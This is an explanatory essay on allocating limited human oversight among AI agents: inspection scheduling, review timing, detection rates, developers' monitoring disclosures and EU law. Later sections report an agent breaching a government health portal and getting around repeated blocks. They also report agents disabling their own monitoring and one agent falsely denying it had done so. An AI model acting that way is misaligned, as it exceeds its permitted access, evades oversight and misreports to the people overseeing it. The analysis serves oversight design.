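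Checking every possible plan quickly becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. If each agent can be in 30 conditions, three agents have 27,000 combinations and 20 agents have more than 10²⁹. Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that an efficient exact method for the general problem is very unlikely to exist.

In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way round this. Suppose the principal only has to average *K* inspections per period, and pays a price for each one. It can then decide separately for each agent whether inspecting it today is worth the price. An agent's Whittle index is the price at which inspecting it now and waiting are equally good. Whittle's rule is to inspect the *K* agents with the highest indexes.

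In the three-agent example, the index has a simple formula. If the principal inspects an agent every *n* days, its average daily cost is the price plus the expected losses between inspections, all divided by *n*. Waiting one more day adds that day's expected loss but spreads the price over *n* + 1 days. The two averages are equal when the price is:

index = *n* × expected loss today − total expected loss on earlier days since the last inspection

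The index is about $474 for B (25 × $39.65 − $517), $193 for A and $112 for C, so the principal should inspect B today, even though B has the smallest expected loss. After a few days, the rule settles into a nine-day rotation with four inspections each of A and C and one of B. This schedule loses $39.86 a day, about 18% less than either simple rule.

The relaxed problem also shows how much the index could still improve. If the principal only had to average one inspection a day, the right price would be $58 and the lowest possible loss would be $38.98 a day. No schedule of exactly one inspection a day can do better, so the index is within 2.3% of the best possible result here. The $58 also roughly estimates the value of one extra inspection, which can help a principal decide whether to hire another reviewer.

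### When the index is a poor guide

The index makes sense only if a principal that would wait to inspect an agent in a given condition at one price would also wait at any higher price. Researchers call this property indexability. It holds in the example because an agent's expected loss only grows between inspections. Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability, and Niño-Mora notes that many later papers assume part of the proof that their own models have it.

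Even with indexability, the rule is usually only approximately optimal. Whittle conjectured that its average result per agent approaches the best possible as the numbers of agents and inspections grow in proportion. Later researchers proved this only under further conditions, which people who use the index often do not check.

*Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly the Whittle index can fail. Suppose a health programme can phone half of its patients in each period. Half of the patients are "greedy" and take part for one period after their first call, which is worth 1, then drop out whatever the programme does. The others are "reliable" and are worth slightly less per period, say 0.9, but keep taking part as long as they are called every period. Any patient who misses a call leaves for good.

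The programme should call the reliable patients, but the index ranks the greedy ones first because a single call to them brings slightly more benefit. By the next period, all the reliable patients have gone. If the programme discounts future benefits by 1% per period, the best policy is worth at least 90 times as much as the index policy.

The index fails here because it assumes that calls are equally scarce in every period. After the first period, the greedy patients would have left anyway, and the programme would have had enough calls for everyone who remained. An AI agent poses a similar risk if neglecting it does permanent damage, for example by driving away a customer for good. The three-agent example avoids this problem because an inspection always fully restores the agent.

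Ghosh and colleagues propose planning for the proportion of agents in each condition, as if there were infinitely many agents, then converting the plan into decisions about real ones. The method does not require indexability. Its total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of agents, so the shortfall per agent shrinks as the number grows. The method would suit a company with hundreds of copies of a few kinds of agent better than one with three different agents.

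Restless bandit models also assume that agents change independently. If ten copies of one model all drift after the same update, a reviewer using a separate index for each copy would examine the same fault repeatedly.

### Why quiet places still need watching

The principal in the example knew how often each agent drifts. In practice, a principal has to learn where the problems are from its inspections, which only reveal problems where it looks. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies the consequences of this limitation.

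In their model, the risk at some place, such as a group of accounts or part of a network, switches between high and low without the principal seeing it. Infractions can happen only when the risk is high, so detecting one proves that the risk is high. If the principal looks and finds nothing, its estimate of the risk falls. When nobody looks, the estimate moves back towards its long-run average.

They compare three ways of deciding when to look. A static principal ignores past detections. A myopic principal uses them to update its estimate and looks when the harm it expects to prevent now exceeds the cost of looking. A far-sighted principal also counts the value of what it would learn for later decisions.

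The myopic principal does no better in the long run than the static one. Suppose the principal loses 1 for each undetected infraction and 1.5 for each period of constant monitoring, and a high-risk place produces four infractions per period. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the chance of high risk is above 37.5%. If the risk switches in each direction at a rate of once per period, the long-run chance of high risk is 50%, so the static principal always monitors and loses 1.5 per period.

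The myopic principal also looks constantly at first. During a quiet spell its estimate falls to 37.5%, where looking and not looking cost the same. If it then stopped looking, the estimate would rise again, so it looks about 27% of the time, just enough to hold the estimate steady. It never becomes confident enough in the place's safety to gain by skipping an inspection, so its average cost is also 1.5 per period.

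The far-sighted principal keeps looking even when its estimate falls below 37.5%. At that moment, the loss from looking slightly exceeds the gain, but the principal becomes more certain when the place is safe and notices sooner when the risk returns. To hold its estimate at 30%, for example, it would have to look about 48% of the time. A quiet place therefore still gets some attention, though less than a troubled one. If infractions are very rare or very common, all three principals end up doing the same thing, because the data would not change the decision.

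Myopic use of the data can be worthwhile when third parties complain, because the principal keeps learning about places it has stopped inspecting. This is another reason to combine inspections with alarms.

Che and colleagues also consider offenders who weigh the chance of detection. The far-sighted principal's extra inspections deter some infractions, and raising the penalty reduces them further. A higher penalty would not reduce infractions with a static or myopic principal, just as it does not in Agarwal and colleagues' model of a solver and its auditor. But the far-sighted principal loses its whole advantage if offenders can see the detection record the principal sees. If an AI agent responds to the chance of inspection, the principal should probably not give it access to the results of past inspections.

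When several places compete for the same inspectors, one proposal is to rank them by a Whittle index that includes the value of learning. A detection moves a place to the top of the list. A place's index tends to fall as inspections find nothing, while the index of a neglected place may rise until it is inspected.

### Agents that are expensive to inspect

Inspections also take different amounts of time. If B's logs are so long that checking them takes as long as five ordinary inspections, its index per unit of time falls from $474 to $95, below both A and C. Ranking agents this way makes sense for a principal with a fixed amount of time for inspections, but it rewards an agent for being hard to inspect.

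Fallah and Jordan (2023) model this problem in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*. A principal pays several agents, each of which decides whether to take a costly safety step. An inspection reveals only whether an agent took the step. An agent that skips the step loses its pay if an inspection reveals this or an accident happens.

For example, suppose the safety step costs an agent $20 and skipping it causes an accident 5% of the time. If the agent expects to earn $100, it will take the step only if the chance of an inspection is at least 16%. With pay of $200, a 5% chance is enough, and with $400 the principal doesn't need to inspect at all. Pay can therefore substitute for inspection, and when inspections become more expensive, the best contract has higher pay and fewer inspections.

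When agents share an inspection budget and some take more of it to inspect than others, that difference alone can lead the principal to spend the whole budget on the agents that take less and leave a significant fraction uninspected. Fallah and Jordan point out that agents could exploit this by making themselves harder to monitor.

In this model, higher pay keeps the uninspected agents honest. A principal that skips an AI agent because its logs are unreadable cannot substitute pay for inspection, but it could require shorter, clearer records or account for the effort of inspection when it compares that agent with others.

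### Spacing reviews within one long task

Attention can also run short within a single job. Suppose an agent writes a report in ten stages and its principal has time for only three reviews. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) ask where to put *K* reviews among *T* stages.

In this model, the principal knows what it wants but has not fully explained it. The agent's work moves further from that intention with each stage after a review. The next review corrects a fixed share of the error in those stages and puts the agent back on course. Later reviews take more effort because the reviewer has to read a longer draft.

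Under these assumptions, the best schedule makes the gap before each review at least as long as the gap before the previous one. The result does not cover the stages after the last review. If reviewing takes almost no effort, the gaps should be nearly equal. If the effort rises steeply with the length of the draft, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

For example, suppose the error in a stage equals the number of stages since the last review, a review removes 80% of it, and reading a draft takes effort equivalent to 0.4 units of error per stage. Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 leave 5.4 units of error and take 5.6 units of effort, for a total of 11. Reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 give a total of 12, and reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 give 16.6. Reviewing after stages 1, 2 and 3 is much worse, at 31, because the agent then works alone for seven stages.

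The case for early reviews depends on the reviewer having to reread the whole draft each time. If the reviewer could read only what was new, and reading time were proportional to length, the total reading time would depend only on when the last review took place. The earlier reviews could then be evenly spaced without adding to that total.

Luo and Ding tested five schedules and a version without reviews on two tasks. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 scientific papers, and in the other it built ten web pages. AI models took the place of the human reviewer and also scored the results from 1 to 10.

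| Reviews after stages | Gaps before reviews | Quality of related-work sections | Quality of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Any three reviews were clearly better than none. In the writing task, the differences among the five schedules were within the margin of error, so the early schedules' advantage is that they required less reading. The latest schedule required more than three times as much reading as the earliest.

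The web page experiment provides better evidence against leaving every review to the end, but little evidence about the best spacing. The nearly even schedule scored higher than the one with gaps of 1, 3 and 5. Four of the five schedules also satisfy the principle, because their gaps never get shorter, so the experiment mostly compares schedules that follow the principle with one that doesn't.

The model is about an agent that misunderstands what the principal wants. It does not cover an agent that might behave differently between reviews it can predict, or a single dangerous step late in the task.

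### Reviewing where it improves quality most

When several agents pass work to one another, the principal also has to decide whose work to review. In *Minimal Oversight*, a mathematical proposal, the independent researcher Azevedo (2026) recommends correcting work near the start of such a chain, because one early error can spoil everything built on it. In a simulated software workflow, leaving an early reviewer's work uncorrected reduced quality in all three branches that depended on it. Luo and Ding also favour early review, but because short drafts are quicker to read.

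Azevedo also derives a formula for how much work to delegate under review to an agent that is right a share *s* of the time:

delegated work ∝ *s* × √(*s*(1 − *s*))

The formula allocates the most supervised work to an agent that is right 75% of the time. Azevedo reasons that much of a weaker agent's output would need redoing, while reviewing a stronger agent seldom finds an error. Because the formula allocates work, not hours of review, it doesn't mean that reviewers should spend most of their time on those agents. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets less work because the formula uses a measure of cost that rises steeply as an agent approaches perfection, which many principals would not share.

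Review can hide a weak agent. If an agent gets 67% of its work right and reviewers correct 70% of the errors, the finished work is about 90% right. A principal who sees only the finished work may decide that the agent needs less review, and quality will then fall. The principal should therefore record how good the work was before anyone corrected it.

Sometimes no way of dividing attention is good enough. If an agent gets 55% of its work right, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they look at, and the principal needs 80% of the finished work to be right, reviewers have to check at least 85% of the work. A principal who can check only half needs a better agent or better reviewers.

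Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, and did not compare it with strong alternatives such as the bandit methods above. Little evidence supports the formula, but the advice to review early work and record uncorrected quality is sensible without it.

### Which questions to answer first

Agents also take up human attention by asking questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that can send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

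Once an agent has finished its other work and is waiting for an answer, it should keep searching while:

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

Suppose getting an answer from a person counts as a loss of 1, each period of delay adds a loss of 1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search then avoids an expected loss of 3, so a search that adds a loss of 0.1 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search would find it half the time if it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure.

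When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With these numbers, if the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If the penalty is 8, it should search three times before asking.

An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner than one without, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching instead of asking would delay it. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

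No score calculated for each task separately, including a Whittle index, can always identify which question a person should answer first. In another example, the penalty for each period of delay is 4 on task A, 1 on task B and 0.5 on task C. If an agent searches for the answer itself, its chance of finding it is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, they should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

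Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing one person. If neither agent can find its own answer or has other work to do, the less urgent task waits longer. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, that extra wait adds a penalty of 2. Their method adds up these pairwise penalties to estimate the effect of each decision. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible penalty on average, and its penalty was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first.

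They also tried the method with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on purchasing tasks, with a program playing the human. When searches were expensive and the human was available a quarter of the time, the method saved 11% on average compared with a rule that ignored the other agents' needs, though the savings varied widely among the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when searches were expensive but the human was always available.

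Answering a question takes time away from inspections as well as from other questions. In the three-agent example, an extra inspection is worth about $58, so a question that takes as long to answer should replace an inspection only if the answer is worth more than that. Questions are easy to put first because somebody is visibly waiting, while an agent that has drifted does not ask for anything. A principal could set aside some time for inspections before opening the queue of questions.

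### When the risk estimates are wrong

Most of these models assume that the principal knows quantities it would have to estimate in practice, such as how fast an agent drifts, how much a failure costs, or how likely a search is to succeed. Small errors often do limited harm. Suppose agent B has a 10% chance of drifting each night, but the principal believes the chance is 2%. The nine-day rotation then loses about $64 a day, compared with $55 if the principal used the right figure.

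The principal could notice this mistake, because it would find that B had drifted in 61% of inspections instead of the expected 17%. It would be worse to believe that B never drifts. B's index would then always be zero, so the principal would never inspect it or discover the error.

Wang and colleagues tested their method with wrong estimates of search success and human availability. Its average cost was still within 0.74% of the best possible, but in the worst case it was 10% above. When the method assumed the person was less available than they were, it did slightly worse on average than the simpler rule that ignores the other agents.

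A principal can also learn while it checks. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human checks among many tasks when the aim is to correct AI estimates as accurately as possible. If the principal knew how uncertain each task was, the ideal number of checks would be proportional to:

√(importance × remaining variance ÷ cost of a check)

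The remaining variance is the variation in human answers that the AI's prediction doesn't explain. If the prediction were no help, and a principal wanted to measure fault rates of 9% and 1% in two equally important kinds of work, the first would get about 2.9 times as many checks, even though its fault rate is nine times as high.

The method does not require the variances in advance. It gives each new check to the task where it might reduce error most for its cost, favoring tasks with more remaining uncertainty. In a simulation with 2,000 checks, the expected error of its allocation was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for equal checking. On a real survey with 68 questions, however, it needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than equal checking to reach the same accuracy. The savings are larger when tasks differ more in importance, difficulty and cost, so equal checking may be good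 enough for agents that do similar work.

These checks measure average accuracy and could still miss rare dangerous failures. A principal with poor risk estimates can reserve some inspections for agents chosen at random, including those with the lowest indexes. In the three-agent example, a random inspection of B every few weeks would slightly reduce efficiency if B never drifted, but would eventually show that the estimate was wrong if it did.

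## Review before or after the action, and how well whole systems detect

After choosing which actions to review, a principal has to decide when to review them. A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, or read the log afterwards. The timing determines whether the review can prevent a loss, limit it, or only record it.

### Before, during or after

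Suppose, as before, that agents take 10,000 actions a day and an alarm flags 104 of them, 4 of which are bad. A review takes 30 seconds, and the reviewer usually answers ten minutes after the alarm.

If flagged actions have to wait for approval, the agents together lose about 17 hours a day, nearly all of it on harmless actions, but a bad action that the reviewer refuses does no harm. If every action had to wait ten minutes, the agents would lose nearly 1,700 hours a day.

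With interruption, the monitor scores an action while it runs, and the agent stops if the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose an agent starts sending the wrong message to 10,000 customers, at 100 a minute. If the monitor pauses the agent after two minutes, 200 customers get the message. If the agent keeps running until a person responds to the alarm ten minutes later, 1,200 do. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning finds all 10,000 messages already sent. After an incident with its own agents, OpenAI called for safeguards that operate at the speed of the agents.

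Reviewing the log after an agent acts doesn't delay its work, and the reviewer can see how each action turned out. But any harm continues until someone reads the log and responds.

| Timing | Delay to the work | Harm possible before discovery | Attention used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Every action that needs approval waits | None, if the reviewer refuses the bad action | One prompt decision per request |
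| Interruption during the work | Only the runs that the alarm stops | Whatever the agent does before it stops | One prompt decision per alarm |
| Review afterwards | None | Everything up to the review, and anything irreversible | One decision per record, at a convenient time |

Reviewing 104 flags takes 52 minutes, whether the review comes before or after the agents act. But if the agents run all night and have to stop and wait for a reviewer's answer, somebody must be on call for 24 hours to do those 52 minutes of work. A reviewer who reads the log afterwards can do it in one sitting.

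The timing of review also depends on how fast the monitor is. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions after they happen, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

### A rule for holding an action

Suppose the principal is going to review an action anyway, and is choosing between holding it for approval and reviewing it later. Holding it is better when:

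*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) > (1 − *p*) × *w*

As in the threshold formula, *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *L* is the loss if nobody corrects it, and *w* is the loss from disrupting a harmless action, here by delaying it. The new term, *s*, is the share of *L* that a later review could still avoid. The formula omits the cost of the review because the principal pays it whether the review comes before or after the action. If reviewers recognise only a fraction of bad actions, the left side shrinks to that fraction of its value.

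The value of *s* is close to 100% if the principal can undo the action or the harm builds up slowly, and close to zero if the harm is immediate and permanent. The monitor's accuracy affects *p*. In the example, a flag raises *p* from 0.1% to 3.8%.

The table applies the rule to flagged actions, with *w* at $2 and invented values for the rest.

| Flagged action | Loss if bad | Share a later review could avoid | Expected gain from holding | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
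|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | $20 | 90% | $0.08 | $1.92 | Review later |
| Delete a draft folder that has a snapshot | $200 | 95% | $0.38 | $1.92 | Review later |
| Send a $500 payment | $500 | 20% | $15 | $1.92 | Hold |
| Delete a database that has no backup | $50,000 | 0% | $1,923 | $1.92 | Hold |

The two deletions are treated differently because of the snapshot as well as the size of the loss. A principal that tests its backups can therefore let agents delete more without asking for approval.

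Unflagged actions normally get no review, so holding one also adds the $1 cost of a review. In the example, about 0.06% of unflagged actions are bad, so holding one is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds about $5,000. Deletions of databases without backups and very large payments should therefore wait for a person even when unflagged, and a fixed rule can enforce that.

Interrupting an action works best when harm builds up slowly enough for the monitor to react, but it works only if the monitor recognises the failure. For example, if an alarm catches 40% of bad mailings and stops each one after 2% of the messages have gone out, it prevents at most about 39% of the harm. Reviewing every mailing before it is sent could prevent much more, but it would delay them all.

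### Criteria for real-time detection

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, has proposed criteria for which agents need real-time failure detection. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines this as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. The need for it depends on the stakes and reversibility of the agent's actions, and on what the agent's design enables it to do.

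In the rule, *L* represents stakes and *s* includes reversibility, but there is no separate term for affordances, such as the ability to choose and combine tools freely or keep a memory between sessions. These can make failures subtler or let one failure cause others. For example, an agent that saves a wrong bank account number to its memory could misdirect payments for weeks, so the loss from that one action is hard to estimate.

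The criteria mostly agree with the rule on the three kinds of action. The Partnership counts access to sensitive personal or financial data as high-stakes, even though reading a file changes nothing, so an agent that opens customers' bank records needs closer monitoring than one that opens a project file. It lists payments, deletions and sending communications as irreversible. These categories are quick to apply but rough, since a tested backup can make a deletion reversible.

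The list of reversible cases includes agents in a sandbox or test environment, but their actions are reversible only if the environment is really closed. In 2026, several agents reached outside systems during tests.

The Partnership recommends controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is a reason to reserve the full set of controls for agents that could do serious harm.

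### Why an alarm's accuracy is not the system's accuracy

Whether review comes before or after it, a bad action has to pass through several stages before a person recognises it. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 bad cases in an invented system.

| Stage | Share that passes | Bad cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring covers the activity | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags the case | 80% | 760 |
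| Later filters keep the flag | 70% | 532 |
| The reviewer recognises the case as bad | 80% | 426 |

The end-to-end detection rate is the product of these shares:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 43%

A company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of bad cases while its whole system finds fewer than half. A perfect monitor would raise the system's detection rate only to 53%. Removing the filters would raise it to 61% if the reviewers stayed equally accurate, but that is unlikely because they would have many more false alarms to read.

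Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate is measured on the bad cases that got through the earlier stages. For example, the reviewers' 80% must be the share they catch of the bad cases that the monitor flagged and the filters kept, not of all bad cases.

Suppose a system has only a monitor and a reviewer, and each catches 80% of bad cases when tested alone. Multiplying the rates gives 64%. If half of the cases are obvious, and each catches all of those but 60% of the subtle ones, together they catch 68%, because the cases that reach the reviewer are easier than average. If instead the monitor catches all of one half and 60% of the other, and the reviewer does the reverse, together they catch only 60%.

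A principal can avoid some of this by sending test cases through the monitor, the filters and the reviewers together. In the example, reviewers would recognise about 45 of 100 test cases, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. This test does not measure coverage, because the monitor sees every test case.

### What AI developers publish about their monitoring

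AI companies now use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models, where a misbehaving agent could do unusual damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how companies use AI monitors and human reviewers to check this work afterwards.

As far as anyone knows, real attacks by a company's own agents are too rare to measure how well monitors detect them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and count how many the monitors flag.

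GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how effective either company's monitoring is overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. In the invented system, that would mean publishing the 80% but not the 70% that follows it.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is strong evidence that the monitor catches most failures only if employees notice most of them, and they may notice only the obvious ones. Suppose there were 200 failures, employees reported 20, and the monitor flagged those 20 and 40 others. The monitor would have caught every failure that employees reported but missed 70% of all failures.

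OpenAI's monitoring covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Alert counts don't show what the monitor missed, so these figures don't establish how well it detects problems, despite the scale of the monitoring.

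GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment (95% in the example), the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review (80% × 70%, or 56%), and the share of those that reviewers escalate (80%). An outsider could then multiply these figures to get the 43%.

The other two recommendations are to report the time between an attack and its detection, and to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Realism may be the hardest to achieve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model, in limited internal use, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

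The two companies GovAI criticises are also the most open about their offline monitoring, since GovAI knows of no others that have published anything about it so far.

### Finding a breach and telling the victim

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The case would count as a success in a detection rate because OpenAI found it, but the dates in the table are less favourable. Most of them come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The last is from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

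| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
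| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. Such a review can find old failures that alarms missed, but this one came far too late to interrupt the breach. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach either.

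OpenAI took at least another 29 days to send a notification. It attributed this delay to validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notification to a public mailbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff therefore had to distinguish a true warning from false ones, much as reviewers must distinguish real failures from false alarms in their queue.

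Public disclosure came two weeks after the email. OpenAI had published its first six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September without mentioning this case. Under its reporting framework, OpenAI takes longer to disclose incidents that affect outsiders, for security reasons. Announcing a vulnerability before the owner has fixed it could help attackers, which is a reason to delay publication but also to tell the owner quickly.

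The known harm was small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But the vulnerability was still there in September, so anyone else who discovered it during those months could apparently have used it.

OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims and would welcome laws requiring them to do so. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory through legislation due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

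### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

An agent that can change software may be able to change its monitor, so coverage in the invented system may not stay at 95%. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases from that month, both during ordinary coding work. The Pulse of NH reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one agent suppressed alerts to the security team, and another removed a monitoring integration and then falsely told the user that it had not.

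Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI did not rate the cases among its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company does not yet have a satisfying explanation for them, and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

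Tests with synthetic attacks would not reveal this problem, because the monitor is always running during these tests. If coverage in the invented system fell from 95% to 75%, the end-to-end rate would fall from 43% to 34%, but the monitor would still flag 80% of the test cases. If agents that misbehave are more likely to switch their monitors off, the lost coverage would also disproportionately affect those agents.

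The principal can no longer see the work whether or not the agents meant to escape oversight, though their intent matters for predicting what they will do next. Under the rule for holding actions, a change to a monitor should wait for approval, because a later review may never find what happened while the monitor was off. OpenAI is making it harder for its models to disable monitoring. A principal could also run a separate program that the agents cannot access, which compares the list of running agents with the list of agents sending records and raises an alarm when a running agent stops sending them.

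### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. It decides whether an AI system is high-risk mainly by how people use it, so the same agent might be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it edits a website.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely.

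These duties let people stop a system while it is running or reverse its output afterwards, but don't require them to approve every action. They explicitly require a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

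The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other laws. Six months would have been long enough for a review like OpenAI's, which found a breach within 54 days, but a slow drift could continue for longer.

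Neither article sets a detection rate or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A company could appoint a trained overseer, provide a stop button and still find fewer than half of its systems' failures. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that effective oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives both dates. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate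 rule covers systems for public authorities.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes partly to late technical standards. The final text, published in July, also requires the Commission to issue guidance on monitoring plans for systems already in use, but that guidance is not due until September 2, 2027. That leaves providers only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

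### Whether the tools are ready

Legislators can require effective oversight before anyone knows how to provide it for thousands of agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators assume that monitoring infrastructure is more mature than it is. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI's criteria, so the two works are not independent.

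One example is a bank whose agents verify new clients. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and some of the records belong to other companies that do not share them. Checking the work in real time requires more computing. When a monitor flags a possible violation, someone still has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. That decision takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

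The point about computing overhead is the weakest part of the argument. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of one set of real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by checking in stages. Similar savings are harder to imagine for expert reviewers, and no classifier can make up for missing records.

They advise companies to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily and to record only the useful details. They also want the industry to agree on a common format for agents' records that includes privacy protections. Companies can start on the first two immediately, but a common format will take longer.

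Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do is no substitute for watching them, because restrictions work only against failures somebody predicted. The Medicare case supports their argument, since the agent found a way around repeated blocks on the portal.
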